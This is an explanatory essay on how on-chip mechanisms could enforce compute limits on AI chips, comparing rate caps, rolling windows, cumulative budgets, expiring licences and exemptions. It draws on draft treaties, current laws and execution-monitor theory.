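# Stateless Caps and Cumulative Limits in Policy Languages for AI Chips

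## Five kinds of limit a chip can be told to enforce

AI chips are processors designed for the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI systems. Developers link thousands of them in data centres, so a government can try to count and limit the arithmetic itself, which the field calls compute. Compute is commonly measured either as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) or as a rate, in operations per second (FLOP/s). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an international agreement could state its threshold in either.

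Some engineers and policy researchers propose building the check into the hardware. A small trusted processor beside each AI chip would meter the chip's work, compare it with limits that several states have agreed on, and either report or stop anything beyond them. Someone has to write those limits in a form the processor can apply. The processor can check a limit on speed just by reading a meter, but to check a limit on the past month's work, it must also keep a record of that month, and rival governments must be satisfied that nobody has altered the record.

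### Why states might want the check on the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, starts from the premise that major states are reluctant to restrain their own AI developers without credible assurance that competitors are doing the same. If states inspected one another thoroughly enough to provide that assurance, they would expose how each side trains its systems, which might speed up the race the inspections were meant to slow. A neutral inspector who reported only the conclusion would avoid this, but there are few bodies, if any, to which all the major powers would grant such access. The study therefore proposes using the hardware itself for the inspection. The device has access to the details of the work and releases only a signed statement, for example that a given model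 took less than some number of FLOP to train.

The nuclear test ban talks are an example of what can happen when this problem goes unsolved. According to an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, the talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, and they also make verification a central part of it because the parties do not trust each other.

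US-China diplomacy on AI is at an early stage. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to open a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two months later *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western authors, examined how governance goals might become concrete, checkable claims. A numerical limit on a chip is about as concrete as such a claim can be.

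The hardware is also at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) can access them. A treaty would need a count that stays accurate even if the chip's owner tries to falsify it.

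### The parts of the system

The *guarantee processor* is a small, auditable processor beside the AI chip that monitors the chip's use and checks it against the rules. In the design of Petrie and colleagues, data and instructions pass through it in both directions between the AI chip and the outside world. In a companion study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue for using a separate processor rather than the AI chip itself because it can be smaller and simpler, is under less pressure to be fast, and has a design that its makers can publish without revealing trade secrets.

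Both chips sit inside a *secure enclosure*, a casing that protects them from physical interference. If somebody tries to open it, sensors trigger the device to erase the secret keys it uses to sign its statements. The designers can also make the intrusion blow many microscopic fuses, which disables the AI chip completely.

A *licence* is a signed message that authorizes a chip to run, usually for a limited time or amount of work. The *issuer* is the party or group of parties that signs it. The chip is made to depend on a steady supply of licences because its owner controls which messages reach it and could block a "stop" signal, as Petrie and colleagues observe. A licence can expire without the chip receiving any message.

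The *policy language* is the formal language in which the parties write the chip's rules. A very simple language might allow only one sentence, "the rate must not exceed R", and the parties would negotiate R. In a richer one, they could write that until the end of the year, a data centre may do only a set amount of work in any 30 days, except for approved jobs. When Petrie and colleagues consider rules that would restrict future rules, they find that the language has to be general enough to be flexible, yet simple enough that people can work out whether a given rule amounts to a backdoor or a kill switch.

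All of this affects the *trusted base* (computer scientists call it the trusted computing base), which is all the hardware and code that must work correctly for the rule to hold. It includes the guarantee processor, the enclosure, the signing keys and the program that interprets the policy language. It also includes any memory, clock or source of outside information that a particular rule depends on. Within the data centre, only a fault in the trusted base can make a forbidden computation pass as a permitted one.

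Rival states therefore have to inspect, in effect, everything in the trusted base, which is laborious. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest running the same instructions on guarantee processors from different manufacturers and checking that the outputs match. The third study in the series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), extends that idea to two hostile blocs that each supply one processor. Even then, both blocs must either trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs or nest one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

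Some researchers would rather not depend on a shared processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead builds on methods that observe a cluster's network traffic from outside the chips.

### Reporting a breach and blocking the work

A device can *verify* a rule by producing reliable evidence of whether the chip's use has complied with it, leaving the response to people, or *enforce* the rule by blocking work that would break it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, define verification, for export controls, as obtaining information that determines with high confidence whether a violation has occurred. They stress that their mechanisms detect violations and do not enforce compliance on their own. The think tank IFP compares on-chip verification with the odometer, which let sellers of used cars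 prove how far a car had travelled but did not limit how far it could go.

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of international agreement, one based on verification and the other on enforced rules. Under the first, nothing on the chip prevents a violation, but the other states would learn of it and retaliate, probably by abandoning their own restraint. Under the second, the chips apply a common ruleset that can be changed only with the signatures of all, or a large fraction, of the participants, so no state can withdraw suddenly. The danger is that one state might find a flaw, free its own chips from the rules, and refuse to sign any change that would release the others. Largely for this reason, Aarne and Petrie judge verification more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which they think implausible at present. As a middle course, an owner can voluntarily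 bind its chips to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to revoke it early.

The choice between verification and a guarantee about future use affects the hardware. For verification, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for the enclosure to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could interfere with a large number of devices unnoticed. A guarantee about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the checks.

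Inspection and enforcement also differ in timing. An inspector can add up last month's logs next week, but an enforcing device must determine whether an operation is allowed before running it. All the information this depends on must therefore already be in the device and correct.

### The five limits

*State* here means anything the enforcing device must remember from the past to decide what is allowed now. The device can check a *stateless rule* from present measurements alone, but it needs a record of past use to check a *stateful rule*. Let r(t) be the rate of use at time t, in FLOP/s or another unit the device can meter.

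| Kind of limit | Condition | What the device must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous cap | r(t) ≤ R at all times | Nothing from the past |
| Rolling-window cap | ∫ r(s) ds from t − W to t is at most B, for every t | Recent history |
| Cumulative budget | ∫ r(s) ds from the start to t is at most B, for every t | One total |
| Time-bounded permission | r(t) > 0 only if t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂ | A clock |
| Conditional exemption | Limit L₁ applies if a stated fact holds, L₂ otherwise | An authenticated fact |

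An *instantaneous cap* limits a quantity, such as speed or the number of chips linked together, at each moment. A FLOP/s meter has to count operations over a short interval to calculate a rate, but it can discard the count as soon as it has compared the rate with the cap.

A *rolling-window cap* limits total use within any period of length W, such as any 30 consecutive days. As the window moves forward, old use drops out of it, so the device must record when work took place as well as how much there was. A counter that resets on the first of each month enforces a weaker limit, because the owner can run the chips hard at the end of one month and again at the start of the next.

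A *cumulative budget* limits total use since a fixed starting point. Checking it takes only one running total, so it needs less memory than the rolling window and no clock. However, an error in the running total is permanent, whereas if a device with a 30-day window loses its records, the loss stops affecting the limit after 30 days. The obvious attack is *rollback*, in which the owner restores an older copy of the stored total so that use since then is not counted.

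A *time-bounded permission* is an authorization that expires. If it expires at a set time, the device needs only a clock that the owner cannot turn back or stop, and no record of use. If it expires after a set amount of use, the device needs a counter instead, and the permission works like a small budget that the issuer can renew. Most licence proposals take one of these two forms.

A *conditional exemption* lifts or changes a limit when a stated condition is met. Petrie and colleagues would exempt clusters that are too small to be dangerous and have a slow enough connection to the outside world. They would also exempt particular jobs that authorities have signed as safe. Aarne and Petrie imagine a stricter scheme for use after a serious incident. It would ban all work above a moderate FLOP threshold, and the parties would gradually add exceptions.

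The device can establish some of these facts from its surroundings, such as the size of the cluster. For others, it needs a signed message from a trusted party, which then becomes part of the trusted base. Some facts it cannot establish at all. For example, if a user searches a piece of software for weaknesses, the device cannot determine whether the user intends to fix them or exploit them.

The five kinds of limit cannot be ranked in a single order, because some depend on trusting different things, such as a clock or a running total. They can be combined, and a realistic rule would probably use several.

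### One trace through all five

Suppose a chip runs for seven hours and does 10 units of work in each hour except the third and fourth, when it is idle.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in the hour | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Use in the latest 3 hours | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total since the start | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

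A cap of 10 per hour is never breached. The meter reads the same in hour 7 as in hour 1, and the cap treats the two hours alike.

A cumulative budget of 35 is breached in hour 6, when the total rises from 30 to 40, about halfway through the hour if the work is steady. A limit of 20 in any 3 hours allows the first burst of work and the start of the second, but is breached in hour 7, when the total for the latest three hours reaches 30. A counter that reset every three hours would have missed this breach, because it would have shown 20 for hours 1 to 3, 20 for hours 4 to 6, and 10 so far in the next period.

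If the chip's permission ends after hour 4, its first operation in hour 5 breaches the limit, no matter how much work it did earlier.

Suppose the work of hours 5 to 7 is exempt from the two totals, perhaps because the parties have approved that particular job. Only the first 20 units then count, so the cumulative total stays at 20, the three-hour figure never exceeds 20, and neither limit is breached. The expired permission is still a problem, since the exemption applies only to the totals. The approval must also be genuine, because a forged one would remove 30 units from the count.

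These verdicts assume a device that only reports. An enforcing device would have changed the trace. Under the budget, it would have allowed 5 units in hour 6 and nothing after that unless the parties raised the limit. Under the rolling window, it would have blocked work in hour 7 and allowed it again in hour 8, as the work from hour 5 began to drop out of the window.

A tight enough rate cap can enforce a total over a fixed period without memory. A chip that never exceeds a rate R cannot do more than R × W in any period of length W, so a cap of 6⅔ per hour guarantees no more than 20 in any 3 hours, and a cap of 5 per hour guarantees no more than 35 over the seven hours. But either cap would have slowed the chip in hours 1 and 2, when it was within both totals. No cap above zero can enforce a budget with no end date, because a chip running steadily at any rate would eventually use up the budget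 and keep going.

A more expressive language thus lets the parties forbid what worries them while forbidding less of everything else. But it also requires adding a protected memory, a clock or a channel for outside facts to the trusted base, and each addition is something a rival can attack and an inspector must examine. States negotiating such a language would have to decide how much additional inspection they would accept for how much expressiveness.

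## What draft treaties and laws would ask a chip to check

No treaty limiting AI compute is in force. Researchers and campaigners have drafted some, legislators have put compute thresholds into laws that companies apply by counting their own compute, and AI developers have recently proposed limits on themselves. These texts are useful for seeing what kinds of rule a policy language might have to express, but they are much weaker evidence of what rival states would sign. Most of the drafters want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and governments with other aims might choose other limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes its own thresholds as best guesses that need further study.

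### Thresholds in the drafts

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and listed compute thresholds for four of them. They distinguished strict thresholds, above which an activity is illegal, from regulated thresholds, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the lowest limits. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. A separate ban on post-training, which is further training of an existing model, would start at 10²³ FLOP and is aimed at models that predate the agreement. By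 mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were openly available. Nobody can stop people from using the open models, but the parties could still prevent large modifications to them.

The same draft limits hardware by size, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility open to inspection. The limit applies to chips that share a site, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. A device could check most of this without state, by identifying the other chips it is connected to. But the draft also forbids owners from rotating small groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring, and a device could detect that only from a record of where the chips have been.

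The comparison lists a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), but the original paper does not commit to one. The figure appears there only once, as an example of the ceilings that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing such a ceiling would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap worked on both the comparison and the original paper, so the entry may reflect what the team had in mind.

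*A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and computing above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and would require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. According to a policy brief by ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, the FLOP threshold for licences applies to developers training a model, and the FLOP/s threshold applies to cloud providers and data centres. Presumably the ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s also applies to cloud providers and data centres. Miotti had earlier worked on *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which also had a compute limit as its main provision.

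*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP and a separate limit on inference, the running of a trained model, of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for any one AI system. A system may consist of several connected neural networks and other software, so a meter would have to add up the rates of all the chips serving it. The rate limit would not restrict how fast a developer may train.

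| Draft | Total for training | Rate or size | What the rate or size applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training); approval from 10²² | 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites | Chips in one place or working together |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP; licence from 10²⁵ | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; licence from 10¹⁷ | Data centres and cloud providers |
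| Aguirre | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP; licence from 10²⁵ | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; licence from 10¹⁸ | Inference by one AI system |

The totals in this table are cumulative budgets, and the rates and sizes are instantaneous caps. Koopmanschap and Barten list no rolling-window caps. The drafters are worried about how much computation goes into a model, and care little whether the developer does it in one month or six.

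### Thresholds in current law

Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks, but may continue training. As Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, the Commission can update the threshold without Parliament's full approval. A chip with the threshold fixed in its circuits could not apply the new one.

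California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning would cross the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.

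Both laws use a cumulative total to trigger duties. A chip that helped a company comply would need to keep the total and report it, but would not need to stop the work.

American export controls, by contrast, are based mainly on a property of the chip itself, its total processing performance. This is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. The rules of October 2023 cover data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, and an H100 scores 15,824. An exporter can calculate this score from the data sheet, so the chip doesn't need to measure anything while it runs. A newer rule, in force since November 19, 2026, does depend on use. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres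 that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. In the terms used here this is a conditional rule, but a meter can't check the condition because it depends on who the customers are.

An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating developers rather than models, with a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research or on compute. This yearly total would be closer to a rolling window than anything in the treaty drafts, but it would most naturally be kept in the company's accounts.

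### What goes into the total

The treaty drafts and both laws start a cumulative budget when a training run or a model begins, so a chip would start a new count for each model it worked on. An owner could try to exploit this by calling the next stage of training a new run. SB 53 largely prevents this by adding the compute used for later modifications to the original total. The draft by Scher and colleagues is less clear because it bans any post-training *run* above 10²³ FLOP. Read literally, that would permit five successive runs of 5 × 10²² FLOP each, or 2.5 × 10²³ in all, although inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse.

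The unit of computation also needs a definition, because AI chips can work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that nobody can halve the count by changing format. The meter would have to detect the format of each operation.

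Training data generated by AI systems is harder to account for. Under the preamble to the EU's act, a model's total includes the computation used to generate this data. Aguirre's definitions on the *Keep the Future Human* website go further. They include data preparation and fine-tuning in training compute, and if the data came from another AI model, they also count the computation behind that model. The count continues back through earlier models, stopping only where a human has significantly changed the material.

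This means a later decision can add past work to the total. Suppose a chip spends Monday answering customers' questions, and on Friday the developer decides to train a new model on the answers. Monday's work now counts toward the new model's total. A device that had kept only a running count of training operations could not add that work, so it would also need a log of ordinary use in case some of the outputs became training data. The cut-off is also hard to apply because a chip cannot determine whether a human's change was significant.

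### Approvals and exceptions

Most of the drafts also contain permissions, some of which would be easier to turn into code than others. Scher and colleagues require written approval from both inspectors, which could become a licence that needs two signatures before the job can start. A near-identical text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead lets the developer proceed by default if the international agency has not responded within 30 days, unless the agency has given notice that it needs more time. A chip applying this rule would need a clock and would have to treat silence as consent, so its owner could get permission by blocking the agency's notice until the 30 days had passed.

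Both texts also allow the authorities to exempt safe activities such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the procedures differ. The website's version requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, which a device could check as ten valid signatures. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a technical body grants the exemption and the United States or China can veto it. A veto is another message that an owner could block, so the device would need signed consent from both countries instead.

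Both drafts also let the head of the agency change the FLOP thresholds and the cluster limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A device enforcing this would have to store the old rule and return to it on time. Its clock would have to resist tampering in both directions, because an owner might slow it to delay a licence's expiry or speed it up to end an emergency limit early.

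### Proposals from November 2026

In November 2026, several proposals appeared for slowing AI development without a fixed limit on the size of training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to move computing power away from research that makes AI more capable and to publish how they divide it, for example every two weeks. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of computing power, while serving customers takes 51%.

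Each company would log its work in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), converting different chips into a common unit. The log would also record who ran each job, when, on which model and with what data, and whether the output was later used in training. AI classifiers and human reviewers would decide which jobs counted as capabilities research, which Dean and Larsen concede is hard to define precisely. They argue that the basic version of their scheme could not reliably verify a slowdown, but they think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even against determined cheating.

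Suppose companies agreed on a limit of 20%, and one of them had 100,000 identical chips. These chips provide 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks, so capabilities research could use up to 6.7 million. Dean and Larsen count idle chips as a separate category, so the company knows its full allowance in advance, and the limit works like a budget that resets every two weeks. The company could devote every chip to capabilities research for the last 2.8 days of one period and the first 2.8 days of the next, which would use 40% of the GPU-hours in a two-week span that includes both.

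In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This permission begins at a set time instead of ending at one. To enforce it, a device would need a trustworthy clock, the date the wait began, and some way to tell which model was running and for what purpose. It would not need to count operations. Dean and Larsen suggest that their disclosures could help verify such delays.

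OpenAI's proposal is harder for a chip to check. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only with adequate safeguards. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and better predictions lower it. Two developers could use the same number of operations and reach different perplexities because one had better data or algorithms, so an operation counter cannot check this limit. Somebody would have to test the model and send the device a signed result. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what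 makes models capable and is easy to game.

### Converting a rate or a size into a total

The table shows how long clusters of several sizes take to reach the thresholds in the drafts, if each H100 sustains about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Rate | H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 28 hours | 116 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
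| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 chips partly on the basis of such figures. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's maximum speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, an undeclared cluster of 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the banned level. The 16-chip limit protects the post-training ban less well, since the cluster would reach that ban's threshold of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days.

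The rate limits and totals proposed by Miotti and colleagues are related in a similar way. A data centre at the licensing rate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s takes 3.2 years to reach the licensing total of 10²⁵ FLOP, and one at the maximum rate takes equally long to reach the banned total. At Aguirre's 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 10²⁷ FLOP takes only 116 days, but his rate limit applies to inference, so training could reach that total even sooner.

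A size cap, like a rate cap, bounds a total only for a fixed period. To ensure that an undeclared cluster could not reach 10²⁴ FLOP within ten years, the parties would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about three.

### Whether caps on chips and clusters would be enough

Some of the drafters' reasoning suggests that a chip would never need to keep a total. Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on the speed of unmonitored hardware would make an illegally large training run too slow to be feasible. Inspectors can check such a limit by counting chips and looking at cables, and a device can check it without a record of past use. Nobody has to decide where a training run begins or what it is for. The hardware might also be ready sooner. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that limits on how many chips can be networked would take less than a year of research, while tamper-proof limits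 on total FLOP would take several years.

But a cap low enough to bound the total would also rule out the large data centres that serve customers, which the drafters want to keep. Scher and colleagues would permit clusters of any size in declared facilities. In such a facility, 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours, and a rule based only on the number of chips or their speed would treat this the same as three hours of answering customers' questions. Because the parties have defined the harm as a total, someone has to track how much computation has been done.

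Developers can also divide a job among clusters that are each below the cap. A hundred groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they lost no efficiency by working apart. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on single data centres capable of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The law firm Fenwick warned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that distributed training might let a developer avoid such thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite later work at Google DeepMind, which trained models over connections about a hundred times slower than before with comparable results, and conclude that limits on networking are worth pursuing only together with mechanisms that track or limit total use over time. They acknowledge that totals kept separately on each chip have a similar weakness, because an owner can split a large run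 into pieces that each stay below the limit.

Better algorithms would weaken a size cap too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years, and 16 H100s could train it in 81 days. The same trend would weaken a fixed limit on total computation, though the drafters would ban much of the research behind it. They would prefer to limit a model's abilities directly, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

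Even if a rule requires counting a total, the chip does not have to do the counting. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the developer submits its code, data and an estimate of the total FLOP before a large run, and inspectors are present at the site. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could replace much of this physical access.

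## How much memory each kind of rule needs in theory

A chip that took over this counting from inspectors would have to decide whether to allow each operation before running it, using only what it had recorded so far. Security researchers call a device like this an execution monitor, and they have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce and what it must store to enforce them. Their results apply to any device that observes a sequence of events and can stop it, including a chip like this one.

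### What a monitor can enforce by halting

The basic result comes from Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). His monitor observes a system step by step and halts it if the next step would break the rule. It has no information about what the system will do later, or about what it might have done instead. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules for which every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing the system does can make its conduct compliant again. (The term has no connection with AI safety.)

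Schneider describes these monitors as automata, machines that move between states as events arrive. One of his examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", so the monitor needs only one bit of memory. In the first state the program may do anything, and reading a file moves the automaton to the second. In the second state the automaton has a move for every event except sending a message, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send one.

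A budget works the same way with more states. If the parties allow three jobs, the automaton needs states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each job moves it up by one state, and it has no move out of state 3. A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, counted one operation at a time, needs 10²⁴ + 1 states, which fit in 80 bits, or 10 bytes. An ordinary 8-byte counter would be too small, because at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s it would return to zero after about five hours. Schneider points out that a monitor may need ever more storage to keep a running sum, but the storage for a budget is bounded because the device stops at the limit.

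All five kinds of limit are safety properties, at least in their simple forms. In each case a particular operation breaks the rule, and later restraint cannot undo the breach. A promise that something will eventually happen is not a safety property. If a treaty promises that an owner with a legitimate job will eventually receive approval, a monitor could never identify a breach, because the approval might still come tomorrow however long the owner has waited. Schneider makes the same point about a shop, where a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but cannot make the seller deliver.

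A monitor also cannot exactly enforce a ban on leaking information. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. This matters for chips because states want on-chip checks partly to keep the details of their training private. Schneider notes that in practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule that blocks leaks along with some harmless messages. For example, a guarantee processor might release only fixed-length reports at fixed times.

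In this theory, a stricter rule can always replace the intended one, though it blocks some conduct that the intended rule permits. A low speed cap can therefore replace a limit on the total. Several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules if each can halt the system, so two rival blocs could each supply a small monitor for the rules they care about most. Exemptions cannot be added this way, because an extra monitor can only forbid more. The parties would have to build an exemption into the monitor whose limit it relaxes, and both blocs would have to inspect it there.

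### Monitors with less memory

In Schneider's theory, the automaton may have infinitely many states. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked which rules remain enforceable if the monitor keeps less information. His *shallow history automaton* records which events have occurred, but not in what order or how often.

To prove that this monitor is weaker, Fong uses a rule that permits only the event sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their prefixes. After *a* and *b*, in either order, the monitor's memory holds the same set, so it must allow both *c*, to permit *abcd*, and *d*, to permit *badc*. As a result, it also accepts *abdc*, which the rule forbids.

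The same reasoning applies to budgets. If every unit of work is the same event, the memory is identical after one unit and after two, so a monitor that allows the second unit must also allow every later one. It can enforce a limit of one unit but not two. Still, Fong found that a shallow history is enough for several established security policies, including the "Chinese wall" rule, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's.

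The result depends on how the designer describes the events. Fong observes that if each event includes its position in the sequence, a shallow history is enough to enforce anything a full history can, because the set of past events then contains their order and count. A chip could similarly store the serial number of each single-use approval it accepts and reject any approval whose number is already stored.

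Fong arranges classes of rules by the information they require, from memoryless rules at the bottom to rules that need the full history at the top. Talhi and colleagues later limited how much history a monitor can hold, using what they call bounded history automata. All such results rest on the principle that a monitor with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If two histories require different decisions later, they must leave the monitor in different states. The table applies this to the limits on a chip.

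| Rule | What the memory must distinguish | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on speed or on linked chips | Nothing | None |
| Permission until a set date | Nothing, if there is a clock | None |
| Approval for one use | Used or unused | 1 bit per approval |
| Budget of 10²⁴ FLOP | Every total up to the limit | 80 bits |
| 30-day limit, read every minute | How much work took place in each minute | About 346 kB at 8 bytes per reading |

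### Events that a monitor cannot stop

A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties even with unlimited memory. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. The main example of the second kind is a clock tick.

One rule forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by counting ticks and refusing logins until enough time has passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If no delivery has come when the fourth tick arrives, that tick violates the rule. Halting the system would not prevent the violation, because it would neither stop time nor produce the delivery.

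Basin and colleagues prove that a rule is enforceable exactly when three conditions hold. The rule must already be satisfied before any event occurs. A computer must be able to work out whether a given finite record of events could still belong to a compliant run. Every violation must occur at an event the monitor can prevent.

A rolling-window cap meets the last condition. As time passes, old work drops out of the window and the total falls, so only a new operation can push it over the limit. An expiry date also meets it, because a violation occurs only if the chip tries to run after that date.

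A device cannot enforce a duty to report every 30 days, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes, and the device cannot prevent that. The drafters could instead allow the chip to operate only if the inspectorate has accepted a report within the past 30 days. The device can enforce that rule, and an owner who fails to report loses the use of the chip.

Limits on shares of computing power need similar care. Suppose capabilities research may account for at most 20% of the work in any two weeks. A company does 80 units of work for customers on day 1 and 20 units of research on day 10, then leaves its chips idle. The research share is then exactly 20% until day 15, when the customer work drops out of the window and the share jumps to 100%. Because the chips are idle, the device has no operation to block. Dean and Larsen's scheme avoids this problem because it counts idle chips in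 the total, which keeps the denominator fixed.

Changing the rule can cause the same problem. If the authorities lower a chip's limit below what it has already used, the chip is over the limit as soon as it receives the new one. The rule would have to forbid *further* work while the chip's total exceeds the limit.

A treaty body might want software to check proposed rules for mistakes like these. Basin and colleagues show that the difficulty of the check depends on the language:

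- For rules written as finite automata, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, but the known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.
- For a logic with time limits, it is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the rule. One reason is that a short number in a rule can stand for a long wait: "43,200 minutes" takes a few characters to write, but an automaton has to count all those minutes.
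- For pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack of stored symbols, no program can give the right answer in every case.

These worst cases support Petrie and colleagues' worry that people may be unable to work out what a rule does if the policy language is too general. A short treaty rule might still be easy to check.

Dividing events into preventable and observable ones is a simplification. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) instead orders events by how much control the monitor has over them. For example, a guarantee processor might be able to block an operation but only record a loss of power.

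### Writing a 30-day limit

A policy language for rolling windows needs a way to add up past events. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, add sums, counts and averages to metric first-order temporal logic, a language for statements about who did what and when. Their leading example is a fraud rule, under which no user may withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days. With chips in place of users and computation in place of money, a 30-day limit of B looks like this, with time in minutes:

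□ ∀c. ∀s. [SUMₐ a, τ. ⧫[0, 43200) (work(c, a) ∧ ts(τ))](s; c) → s ≤ B

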